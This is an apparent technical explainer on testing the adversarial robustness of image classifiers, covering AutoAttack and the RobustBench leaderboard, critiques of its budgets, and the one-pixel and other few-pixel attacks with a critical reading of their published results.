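Adversarial training does not guarantee that a defense will hold up. Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training are all variants of it, and they lost 24 to 40 points. Their published accuracies are within 4 points of those measured under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which suggests that their developers had relied on attacks with the same weakness. Accuracy under targeted DLR, the second attack, was 27 to 40 points lower than under cross-entropy on these three networks, compared with half a point lower on the network of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack prints the accuracy after each of its attacks, so a tester can look for such a gap in the log.

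The re-evaluation also changed which defences looked best. Sixteen of the 25 models had published figures above the 47.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network, but seven of those sixteen were less robust than that network under AutoAttack. Adversarial interpolation training had the highest published figure but ranked 17th under AutoAttack.

Some of the smaller drops may have other causes. Developers sometimes evaluated their models on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks because the originals weren't available. Neither is likely to explain a drop of 30 points.

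For one MNIST network, AutoAttack's score is at most 0.64 points above the true robust accuracy. The network was trained so that its robustness on individual images could be proved, and the proofs give a lower bound of 93.32%. AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 93.96%.

### RobustBench and its rules

The AutoAttack results grew into RobustBench, the leaderboard by Croce and colleagues. Each of its tables fixes a dataset, a distance and a budget, and every model in a table faces the standard version of AutoAttack. A model has to meet three conditions:

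1. Its gradients with respect to the image are, in general, not zero.
2. It contains no randomness, so the same image always gives the same output.
3. It doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying an image.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, except for those with formal guarantees. The rules exclude ME-Net and the other randomized defences from the previous section. AutoAttack's record on the leaderboard is good partly because the models whose robustness it is most likely to overestimate can't enter.

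In late 2020, the RobustBench FAQ claimed that, under these restrictions, testers can estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for one particular defence. Croce and colleagues later weakened this to "mostly without adaptive attacks". They also invite outside evaluations, so that developers don't end up with defences that beat only AutoAttack.

The leaderboard therefore has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives the AutoAttack score. The other gives the best known figure, which is the lowest that RobustBench has accepted from any attack, and this figure decides the ranking. A further column marks models on which AutoAttack may be unreliable, though many older entries are listed only as "Unknown".

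Of the 98 defended models in the CIFAR-10 L∞ table on RobustBench, 82 have the same number in both columns. Twelve have a best known figure up to 0.37 points lower. The remaining four differ by 2 to 11 points, and three of these are existing robust networks to which someone added a new component. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 contains another case of this kind:

| Added component | Original network, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
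| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. A neural ODE block passes the features through a differential equation. Under AutoAttack alone, networks with these components scored 1.0 to 4.7 points higher in robust accuracy than the originals. By the best known figures, all four modified networks have lower robust accuracy than the originals.

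The MeanSparse figures fell when a tester ran Auto-PGD with BPDA, a technique that keeps the defence in the forward pass but, when computing gradients, replaces an operation that gives poor gradients with a smoother one. For the neural ODE network, attacking the original network and trying the resulting images on the modified one was enough to lower the figure. The table removes the evidence that the added components help, but it doesn't prove that they do harm, because the original networks may not have been attacked as hard.

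The fourth large difference is for the defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest activations. Its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD.

The two columns may agree only because nobody has submitted a lower figure. The best known column can also omit a lower figure that has been published. The current table lists 52.84% for the network by Qin and colleagues, although the RobustBench table of late 2020 used the developers' figure of 52.81%.

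### The current leaders

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at an L∞ budget of 8/255 was one from 2024 by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 real ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still ranks it first. The top score had been 65.87% in late 2020 and rose to 71.07% with a 2023 network. Many papers still cite 71.07% as the record, although that network is now fourth.

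Bunzel names a different model as the most robust: the first MeanSparse network in the table above, which has an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. That network ranks second by best known robust accuracy, at 73.10%.

On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks a Swin-L network by Xu and colleagues first. Swin-L is a large vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. ImageNet scores are generally lower than CIFAR-10 scores despite the smaller budget. The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel examined average 46.69%.

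*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% L∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images. This result is directly comparable to a RobustBench score only if both use the same ε and the same test images.

### One distance, one budget, one dataset

A score of 73.71% means that AutoAttack, and any other attack RobustBench has recorded for the model, failed on 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images when no value could change by more than 8/255. Changing any part of that description can change the number a great deal. The 2023 paper *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* used one method and one architecture for three separate networks, which appear in three tables:

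| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L2, ε = 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The first and third of these networks rank first in their tables. The difference between 84.97% and 42.66% comes from the task, so neither number measures how robust the training method is in general.

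Nor does a good score carry over to changes that no attacker designed. Croce and colleagues include an example in their documentation that adds heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Network | AutoAttack, L∞, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy in fog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.00% | 74.4% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Rice and colleagues | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 31.1% |

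The network with no measured robustness did best by a wide margin. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on average across the 15 or so kinds of damage in the same collection, including noise and blur. But someone choosing a classifier for an outdoor camera would learn little from the middle column.

The score also doesn't show how much accuracy a robust model loses on unmodified images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, where a figure for the ordinary model existed. On unmodified images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 for L2, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 for L∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

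A small difference between scores means less when fewer images are tested. At about 74% accuracy, a score from 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.44 points, which is the typical error due to the random choice of images. With 1,000 images it is about 1.4 points. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, two runs of Auto-PGD on 50 images leave the network by Carmon and colleagues with 52% accuracy, while the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 images leaves 59.53%. The weaker test gave the lower score because the 50 images happened to be harder.

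So it helps to check what a paper ran under the name AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used both Auto-PGD attacks and Square Attack, without FAB, on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. It reports that its scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same models. This doesn't matter when every model in a comparison is tested the same way, but the gains claimed for some new defences are no larger than that.

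### Are AutoAttack's changes too easy to detect?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue that an L∞ budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even a simple detector recognises the altered images. They also argue that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's don't generalise to larger images.

Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which splits an image into regular patterns from coarse to fine. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then learns to tell attacked images from normal ones by the strength of each pattern. A second version applies the same method to the features inside the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues attacked networks without any defence and multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its images that the detector missed. This gives the percentage of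 images on which the attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, from the image | CIFAR-10, from features | ImageNet at 32 × 32, from the image | ImageNet at 32 × 32, from features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0% | 0% | 0.33% | 0% |
| PGD | 0% | 0% | 11.67% | 0.55% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 0.33% | 11.00% | 0.33% |
| DeepFool | 53.33% | 47.00% | 53.00% | 52.00% |
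| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 42.67% | 40.67% | 48.33% | 51.33% |

The detector caught almost all AutoAttack images but did little better than guessing on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images. With images of 64 × 64 pixels, the share it missed fell from 11% to 4.33% for AutoAttack, but only from 48.33% to 46% for Carlini-Wagner.

In the same table, though, FGSM and PGD were about as easy to detect as AutoAttack. Like most of AutoAttack, they are fixed-budget attacks, which may use all of ε even when a much smaller change would fool an undefended network. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for that smaller change. Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with smaller budgets and report that other attacks still did better against the detector. But they didn't test adversarially trained networks, where even the smallest successful change is larger and might also be easier to detect.

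The detector's task was also easy because none of the attacks was designed to evade it, unlike those that Carlini and Wagner used against detectors in 2017. Another problem is that the measure doesn't count false alarms. If the test sets held equal numbers of normal and attacked images, the reported F1 scores (which combine missed attacks and false alarms) imply that the image-based detector for AutoAttack wrongly flagged about 8% of normal CIFAR-10 images and 34% of normal ImageNet images. The feature-based version's false alarm rate on ImageNet was much lower, at about 0.3%.

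Croce and Hein had partly answered this criticism in 2020, when they wrote that they did not consider AutoAttack the ultimate attack and that it should become "the minimal test for any new defense". A classifier that changes its answer within ε isn't robust at that ε, whether or not another program would detect the attack. This is a good argument for using AutoAttack to find broken defences, and the nine collapsed CIFAR-10 models support it. It doesn't answer the objection that people treat a place on a CIFAR-10 leaderboard as evidence about practical security, and on that point Lorenz and colleagues have the better argument.

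Their criticism still influences which tests people choose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, cites it as one reason for using FGSM and PGD in its main results. The other reason is that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which left little to compare. A smaller ε would also solve that problem while keeping the stronger attack. In two of the paper's experiments, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

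### Stronger attacks: new rankings or new decimals?

In its early FAQ, RobustBench offered to replace AutoAttack as its standard attack if another proved better. Researchers have proposed several alternatives since, but the leaderboard still uses AutoAttack, and its "best known" robust accuracy column shows that the general-purpose alternatives have changed the scores little.

Two of the figures listed as "best known" robust accuracy in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table come from MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues (2024). MALT lowered the top model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66% and the fifth-placed model's from 38.83% to 38.77%. Out of 10,000 test images, that is one more misclassified image for the top model and six more for the fifth. Neither model's rank changed, though the fifth is now only 0.05 points ahead of the sixth.

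Another addition is MultiTargeted, which tries each wrong class in turn as the target. When developers ran it together with AutoAttack, the scores of 11 models in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table fell by 0.01 to 0.13 points. Two neighbouring models, with AutoAttack scores of 62.80% and 62.79%, swapped places, and there were two new ties, at 64.20% and 57.14%.

An evaluation that RobustBench lists as "Adaptive AutoAttack" produced a somewhat larger change. The developers of MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, ran it on their own model. The model's score fell from 70.08% to 69.71% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.91% to 41.80% on CIFAR-100, but its rank relative to nearby models stayed the same in both tables.

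Newer attacks improve speed more than accuracy. The refined Auto-PGD by Al-Najjar and Jelasity nearly matches nine targeted runs in about a seventh of the time, and the L2 combination by Scionis and colleagues needs roughly half as many passes as AutoAttack. These savings help teams that test a model after every change, and they make it practical to use more test images.

The rankings changed much more when testers targeted a particular component. The neural ODE network would be fifth in the CIFAR-10 table by its AutoAttack score but is 16th by the best known estimate of its robust accuracy, and the first MeanSparse network lost first place. A better general attack will probably change the score of an ordinary adversarially trained network by less than a percentage point. When a new defence adds an unusual operation to an existing network, the two most useful extra tests are to attack the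 original network and try the resulting adversarial images on the defended one, and to attack the defended network with a smoother operation substituted in the backward pass.

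## Changing a single pixel with differential evolution

Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack can change only one pixel, but to any colour, whereas Square Attack can change every pixel value by up to ε. Both attacks use only the model's scores, which are class probabilities in the one-pixel attack.

### One pixel, any colour

For a chosen wrong class t, the attack solves

maximise p(t) on the image x + δ, subject to: δ changes at most one pixel, and x + δ stays in [0,1]

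An untargeted attack can minimise the probability of the correct class instead.

A grey image with three pixels is a point in three-dimensional space. A one-pixel attack can move this point along a line parallel to any one of the three axes, as far as the edge of the valid range. An L∞ attack searches a small cube around the point. Most of each line lies outside the cube, so the two attacks search almost entirely different sets of images.

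In the linear two-input example, a one-pixel limit allows changing the second input by 0.25 or the first by 0.33, but not the sign step, which changes both by 0.143. An L∞ limit of 0.15 allows the sign step but neither single-input change.

The difference is larger with more inputs. If a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has a margin of 1 and a slope of 0.02 for each of the 3,072 values, shifting every value by about 0.016, or 4 of the 256 levels, reaches the boundary. Changing one pixel lowers the margin by at most 0.06, because a pixel has only three values, each of which can change by at most 1. If instead the three values of one pixel have slopes of 0.5 and all the others have slopes of zero, changing that pixel can lower the margin by up to 1.5, while an L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers it by only 0.05. A one-pixel attack therefore works only if the classifier reacts unusually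 strongly to one pixel or the image was already close to a boundary.

According to Su and colleagues, only Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had previously mentioned changing an image's predicted class by altering one pixel. They used the idea as a starting point for an attack that changes about 30 pixels, and didn't measure how often one pixel is enough.

### How the search works

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256³ colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. Su and colleagues search them with differential evolution, a general optimisation method that Storn and Price published in 1997. The method keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. Here each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values.

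1. Draw 400 candidates at random.
2. For each candidate, called the parent, pick three candidates a, b and c at random and compute a child: a + 0.5 · (b − c).
3. Change the image as the child specifies and query the model. The child replaces its parent only if it is fitter, which in a targeted attack means that it gives the target class a higher probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the target's probability exceeds 50%.

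Here is one update, with the five numbers in the order column, row, red, green, blue:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10 | 12 | 200 | 50 | 30 |
| b | 20 | 8 | 240 | 90 | 10 |
| c | 14 | 16 | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5 · (b − c) | 3 | −4 | 70 | 30 | −20 |
| Child | 13 | 8 | 270 | 80 | 10 |

A red value of 270 is impossible, so the attacker clips it to 255. The child's pixel, in column 13, row 8, is then a strong orange-red. If the classifier's probability for "dog" is 12% with the parent's pixel, the child replaces the parent if its own pixel raises that to 19%, but not if it lowers it to 9%.

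Su and colleagues leave out crossover, the usual step that mixes parent and child, so the parent contributes nothing to its child's five numbers and only sets the probability that the child has to beat. Since each child is compared with one parent and not with the whole population, a single good candidate can't quickly replace the others, and the search keeps exploring several promising pixels. As the candidates gather around one solution, the differences between them shrink, so the steps become smaller without any step size to tune.

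The search also starts with many extreme colours. Su and colleagues draw positions evenly across the image and colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. About a third of these colour values fall outside the valid range. If the attacker clips them, about two thirds of the first candidates have at least one colour value at its minimum or maximum.

Su and colleagues print the update as a + 0.5 · (b + c), but standard differential evolution subtracts c, so anyone programming the attack from the paper would need to change the plus sign inside the brackets to a minus. With the printed formula, the first children would lie on average at column 33 and row 33, just outside a 32 × 32 image, with an average colour value of 256. The steps also wouldn't shrink as the candidates converged. If all the candidates were identical, their children would have twice their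 values.

*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) prints the plus sign again but describes the step as adding the scaled difference between two candidates, so the sign is almost certainly a misprint. The official code for the one-pixel paper is in Kotyan's repository *Dual Quality Assessment*, and a tester who wants to reproduce the original numbers should check the sign there too.

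### Two versions of CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three kinds of network: an all-convolutional network, Network in Network and VGG16. Their main experiment didn't use the usual CIFAR-10 test images. It used 500 images per network from a version that the competition site Kaggle distributes. That version has 300,000 test images, many of them altered in ways that Kaggle hasn't published. By eye, Su and colleagues could see rotation, clipping, blurring and a few random bad pixels. They later ran the attack on the original test set as well, using only images that the network classified correctly:

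| One-pixel attack | All-convolutional | Network in Network | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle images, untargeted | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle images, targeted | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Original images, untargeted | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original images, targeted | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |

The untargeted success rate averages 68.4% on the Kaggle images and 29.7% on the original ones. People usually quote the first average. In the February 2018 version of the paper, Su and colleagues gave it as a result for "the natural images in CIFAR-10 test dataset" and didn't mention Kaggle in the abstract. In the final abstract, they name the Kaggle set and add that the original set shows "the same vulnerability", but they don't give the lower figures.

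The 68% overstates the effect partly because the Kaggle experiment included images that the network had already misclassified. Su and colleagues appear to have used the network's prediction as the correct class. If the network classifies a cat as a dog and changing one pixel switches the prediction to "cat", the attack counts as a success even though it corrected a mistake.

This can explain only a small part of the gap, though. The all-convolutional network had an accuracy of 86.94%, so it misclassified about 13% of the images. Even if the attack succeeded on all of them, it must also have succeeded on 64% of the correctly classified images to reach 68.71% overall. That is still almost three times the 22.60% on the original set.

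Most of the gap probably comes from the altered images. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the original images, which makes an attack harder. Kaggle had also added bad pixels to some images, and the attack adds one more, so the final image differs from the clean photograph by several pixels rather than one.

A weaker search may also have lowered the figures for the original images. To save time, Su and colleagues cut the population to 300 and the limit to 50 generations, at least for the targeted attacks, because they had noticed that attacks on the Kaggle images "always" succeeded early. Their averages don't fit this. On VGG16, an adversarial image took 20,000 queries on average, which is 50 generations of 400, so some successes must have taken more than 50 generations. Su and colleagues also made small changes to two of the networks between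 the experiments.

An independent test gives results close to the lower figures. In *One Pixel Attack*, a reimplementation by the developer Hyperparticle, the search used 400 candidates and up to 75 generations on CIFAR-10. Its untargeted success rates, from 100 images per network, were:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | One pixel | Three pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 74.9% | 63% | 92% |
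| Plain convolutional network | 88.8% | 13% | 58% |
| Network in Network | 90.8% | 34% | 73% |
| ResNet | 92.3% | 34% | 79% |
| DenseNet | 94.7% | 31% | 71% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.3% | 19% | 58% |
| Capsule network | 79.8% | 19% | 39% |

With 100 images, each of these rates has a standard error of up to 5 points. Even so, only LeNet, a very small network with the lowest accuracy of the seven, comes near 68%. The 34% for Network in Network is close to the 35.20% that Su and colleagues found on the original images.

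None of the three untargeted Kaggle rates corresponds to a whole number of images out of 500 (68.71% would be 343.6 images), while all three untargeted rates for the original images do. The Kaggle rates must come from a different number of images, or from some kind of averaging that the paper doesn't explain. "Between a fifth and about a third of correctly classified images" is a much safer figure to quote for CIFAR-10 than 68%.

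### Which classes change into which

The success rate varied widely between classes. Changing a single pixel could often get a cat classified as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. For most pairs of classes, the attack worked about equally well in both directions. There were some exceptions, such as ships in the original images, which were often misclassified as airplanes, while airplanes were rarely misclassified as ships. Su and colleagues suggest that this depends on the shape of the decision boundary and on how close a class's images lie to it.

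A few images could be misclassified as almost any other class. One photograph of a dog could be turned into any of the other nine classes by changing one pixel, each time with nearly 100% confidence. This was rare even among the Kaggle images, which could be turned into about two of the nine wrong classes on average. For the original images, the targeted success rates in the table imply an average of 0.3 to 0.5 wrong classes per image.

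Allowing the attack to change more pixels helped a lot at first. On the Kaggle images, a three-pixel attack on the all-convolutional network had an untargeted success rate of 86.53%. A five-pixel attack reached 86.34%, but it is unclear on which network, because the table's caption names Network in Network while the text names the all-convolutional network for both tests. The two figures therefore can't show whether the extra two pixels made any difference.

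### ImageNet

Su and colleagues' only ImageNet test was an untargeted attack on AlexNet, an early network with 57.26% accuracy. They resized 150 images to 227 × 227 pixels, and the attack succeeded on 16.04% of them (about 24), with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

The search had 50 times as many pixels to choose from as on CIFAR-10 but the same number of queries, so a longer run would probably find more adversarial examples. The rule for stopping early may also have prevented some successes. The attack minimised the correct class's probability, stopped once it fell below 5%, and only then checked whether another class ranked higher. With 1,000 classes, the correct one can still rank first at 4.9%, so the search would fail even though a slightly lower probability might have changed the answer. Minimising the margin, as Square Attack does, avoids this problem.

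The February 2018 version of the paper reported a higher success rate, 41.22% on 600 images, also against AlexNet. For the later test, Su and colleagues converted the compressed JPEG files to a lossless format before the attack so that compression wouldn't affect the result. They note that how an image is resized or cropped can change the success rate. The preprocessing may account for part of the drop from 41% to 16%, but they don't test this.

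### Random pixels as a control

Does the attack need evolution at all? Su and colleagues compared it with random search on the Kaggle images. For each image, they repeatedly gave a random pixel a random colour and checked whether the answer changed:

| | All-convolutional | Network in Network | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Random search | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |

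Differential evolution beat random search by 19, 31 and 48 points. How much of this gap is due to the method depends on how many tries each search had, and the paper contradicts itself on this. It describes random search as 100 tries per image but then says that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If both used 80,000, the whole gap is due to the method. If random search had only 100 tries, evolution used over a hundred times as many queries, and a longer random search would have closed some of the gap.

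The random-search control is more useful for judging the effect of the images. On the all-convolutional network, random search succeeded on 49.70% of the Kaggle images, while differential evolution succeeded on 22.60% of the original images. Random search on the Kaggle images also had the higher success rate on Network in Network, but not on VGG16. So for two of the three networks, the choice of images affected the success rate more than the choice of search method did.

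### What the attack costs

Su and colleagues report the average number of queries needed to produce an adversarial image:

| Network | Queries | Average change per colour value, in levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network in Network | 12,400 | 133 |
| All-convolutional | 16,000 | 123 |
| VGG16 | 20,000 | 145 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 25,600 | 158 |

A failed run takes more queries because it uses all 100 generations, for a total of 40,400 queries including those for the first population. The untargeted rates on the Kaggle images came from nine targeted runs per image, so an image on which all nine failed took more than 360,000 queries. On the original images, Su and colleagues also ran a direct untargeted attack, and its success rates were within about 3 points of those from the nine targeted runs. A tester who only needs an untargeted result can therefore use the direct attack and avoid most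 of the queries.

The number of queries is also the first thing to check when a paper reports that a model withstood the attack. Torchattacks defaults to a population of 10 and 10 steps, or about 110 queries instead of 40,400. That is little more than the 100 random tries in the control. Even the full search tests only a tiny fraction of the 17 billion possible changes.

### One pixel against all of them

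Su and colleagues set their results on the original images beside published figures for two other untargeted attacks. One is FGSM, and the other is the local search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan:

| Attack | Pixels changed | Network in Network | VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-pixel | 1 | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Local search | About 30 | 97.89% | 97.98% |
| FGSM | 1,024 | 93.67% | 90.93% |

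According to the caption of their table, one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", but the one-pixel success rates in the table are about a third. The table's comparison with other attacks is loose, because the figures for those attacks come from earlier papers and the threat models differ. It doesn't show that the one-pixel attack is stronger than a gradient attack. Even FGSM, the weakest of the common gradient attacks, fooled these kinds of network on more than nine images out of ten. A model that withstands the one-pixel attack may fail completely against PGD.

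The one-pixel attack changes only one pixel per image, so its results measure how many images the classifier then gets wrong, not how many pixels an attacker needs. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack instead searches each image for a small set of pixels that can be changed to make the classifier get it wrong.

The one-pixel attack shows that ordinary networks are vulnerable to changes in a single pixel, and that an attacker can find these changes using only the network's output probabilities. The way a change spreads through the network helps to explain how one pixel can matter. In a network with 3 × 3 filters, one pixel affects a 3 × 3 patch of the first layer's output, a 5 × 5 patch of the second layer's, and so on. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su traced the change through each layer and found that it spreads across the whole image even in very deep networks. At its strongest,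 the disturbance was close to the largest value that the layer had produced for the original image.

Su and colleagues draw a broader conclusion that their results don't support. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by the accumulation of many small changes. Su and colleagues suggest that this accumulation may not be necessary to explain why networks are sensitive to small perturbations, since changing one pixel was enough for many images. But their attack changed that pixel by 123 to 158 levels per colour on average, about half the full range or more, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows at most 8 levels. A network can be vulnerable both to many tiny changes and to one huge change, so the success of one-pixel attacks doesn't weaken Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation.

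### Is the change visible?

Su and colleagues present the number of changed pixels as a measure of how noticeable an attack is. But one pixel, though only 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, is easy to see if it is a bright dot on a dark background. In their 2018 follow-up, they acknowledged that a one-pixel change is hard to make imperceptible because it is concentrated in one place, so they spread the change over five pixels and penalised large colour changes. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce, 2019) also warns that attacks on few pixels typically make large changes to each, which a defender may be able to detect.

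A person might well overlook the changed pixel in a 227 × 227 photograph, but a program might detect it. Su and colleagues discuss two detection methods, which smooth the image or reduce its number of colours, then classify it again and check whether the answer has changed. They don't expect the one-pixel attack to evade such methods much better than other L0 attacks do. They object to the delay, because a security camera or a self-driving car has to process many frames per second, and classifying every frame twice roughly doubles the work.

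## Testing few-pixel robustness beyond the one-pixel attack

A one-pixel attack that fails on a CIFAR-10 image has tried only about 40,000 of the 17 billion possible one-pixel changes, roughly one in 430,000. Trying them all would take two days per image at 100,000 images a second.

A tester can instead try eight extreme colours at every position, setting each of the pixel's three values to its minimum or maximum. This takes 8,192 queries, about a fifth as many as the evolutionary search. It finds the lowest margin that changing one pixel can produce if the margin depends linearly on the pixel's colour, because a linear function on a cube is lowest at a corner. It misses adversarial examples that need a moderate colour. For example, suppose raising a pixel's red value from 0 to r gives a margin of 0.5 − 3r + 3r². The margin is 0.5 at both extremes but −0.25 at r = 0.5.

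Larger images take more queries to check. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that CornerSearch, an earlier few-pixel attack, needs eight queries per pixel for its first phase alone. That is about 400,000 queries for a 224 × 224 pixel photograph.

On MNIST, a tester can try every one-pixel change, because a grey image with 784 pixels and 256 levels has only about 200,000 of them. If none changes the predicted class, the classifier is certain to be robust to one-pixel changes to that image at 8-bit precision. With two pixels, the number rises to about 20 billion.

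In *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) argue that existing one-pixel attacks need too many queries to be practical in many settings. Their tool, OPPSLA, uses training images to generate a small attack program for a given classifier, with conditions that depend on the pixels and the classifier's output. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they report that these programs often need about a tenth as many queries as existing attacks and also work on other classifiers.

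### How one pixel affects the whole network

Vargas and Su drew propagation maps to trace how a one-pixel change spreads through a network. They ran the network on the original and changed images and subtracted the outputs of each layer's filters. At each position, they took either the largest or the average difference across all filters.

The disturbance spread through the network in failed attacks too. In one failed attack on a ResNet, confidence in the correct class fell from 99% to 52%, while in another with a similarly strong disturbance it fell only from 100% to 99%. Across 1,000 attacks (318 successful), the average disturbance in each layer was about the same for successes and failures, although the pixels changed in successful attacks tended to be nearer the centre of the image. The spread therefore explains how one pixel can affect the last layer, but not which pixels change the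 answer. The averages may hide a difference between successes and failures, because the formula as printed doesn't take absolute values, so increases and decreases cancel.

Vargas and Su also tested how much the exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then applied each successful colour change to a different pixel of the same image:

| | LeNet | ResNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original one-pixel attack | 59% | 33% |
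| Same change, random neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change, random pixel anywhere | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The last two rows are shares of the successful attacks. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the small areas of the image that a filter processes together, and not in individual pixels. This is partly right, since changing a neighbouring pixel works far more often than changing a random one. But moving the change by a single pixel still makes about two thirds of the attacks fail. The result means that an attacker can benefit from searching around a promising pixel.

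### Five pixels with smaller colour changes

In the five-pixel version of their attack, Su and colleagues use differential evolution to minimise

0.25 · p(y) + 0.75 · C

where p(y) is the probability of the correct class and C is a cost that grows with the colour changes. The search stops early if this sum falls below 0.007, but on average it used all 40,000 evaluations. Su and colleagues tried two values of the factor that multiplies the difference between candidates, which was 0.5 in the one-pixel attack:

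| Network | Success, factor 0.1 | Average change, in levels | Success, factor 0.5 | Average change, in levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 71.86% | 20.44 | 72.29% | 24.64 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 77.64% | 14.76 | 78.24% | 18.99 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 56.49% | 22.98 | 61.28% | 24.62 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 31.87% | 2.36 | 26.69% | 6.19 |

The abstract combines the CIFAR-10 success rates from the 0.5 setting with the smaller changes from the 0.1 setting, but no single setting achieved both. Even so, the changes are far smaller than the one-pixel attack's 123 to 158 levels per colour value.

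The success rates are harder to interpret because the random test images may have included some that the networks already misclassified. The AlexNet result is especially doubtful. An average change of 2.36 levels in five pixels is tiny, and AlexNet's average confidence in the new class was only 15%, so many of these images were probably close to a decision boundary already.

### Sparse-RS: random search over positions and colours

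Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues, applies the same kind of random search as Square Attack to a limit of k pixels. It needs only the model's scores:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them to their original colours, and give the same number of other pixels random extreme colours.
3. Keep the new image if its margin is lower.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, replacing fewer pixels as the search goes on.

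On ImageNet, Sparse-RS could change 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels and make 10,000 queries. It reduced robust accuracy to 1.8% on a VGG-16 network and 4.2% on a ResNet-50. PGD₀, a white-box version of PGD that limits how many pixels change, reduced it to 13.0% and 18.8%. CornerSearch reduced it to 18% and 28% on a smaller sample, despite using 600,000 queries. When Sparse-RS could change 150 pixels, it succeeded on every VGG-16 image it attacked, with a median of 25 queries.

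Measured robustness depends heavily on whether the attack's limit counts whole pixels or single colour values. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks kept 14.3% accuracy when Sparse-RS could change 24 pixels, and 36.6% when it could change 24 single colour values.

The main experiments with Sparse-RS don't include the original one-pixel attack and allow changes to 12 pixels or more, so they don't show which attack is better when only one pixel can change. With k = 1, each step of Sparse-RS would try another random position and extreme colour. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 such tries would miss about 30% of the 8,192 combinations, so testing every combination once takes fewer tries and is more thorough.

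### Sparse-PGD: separating position from colour

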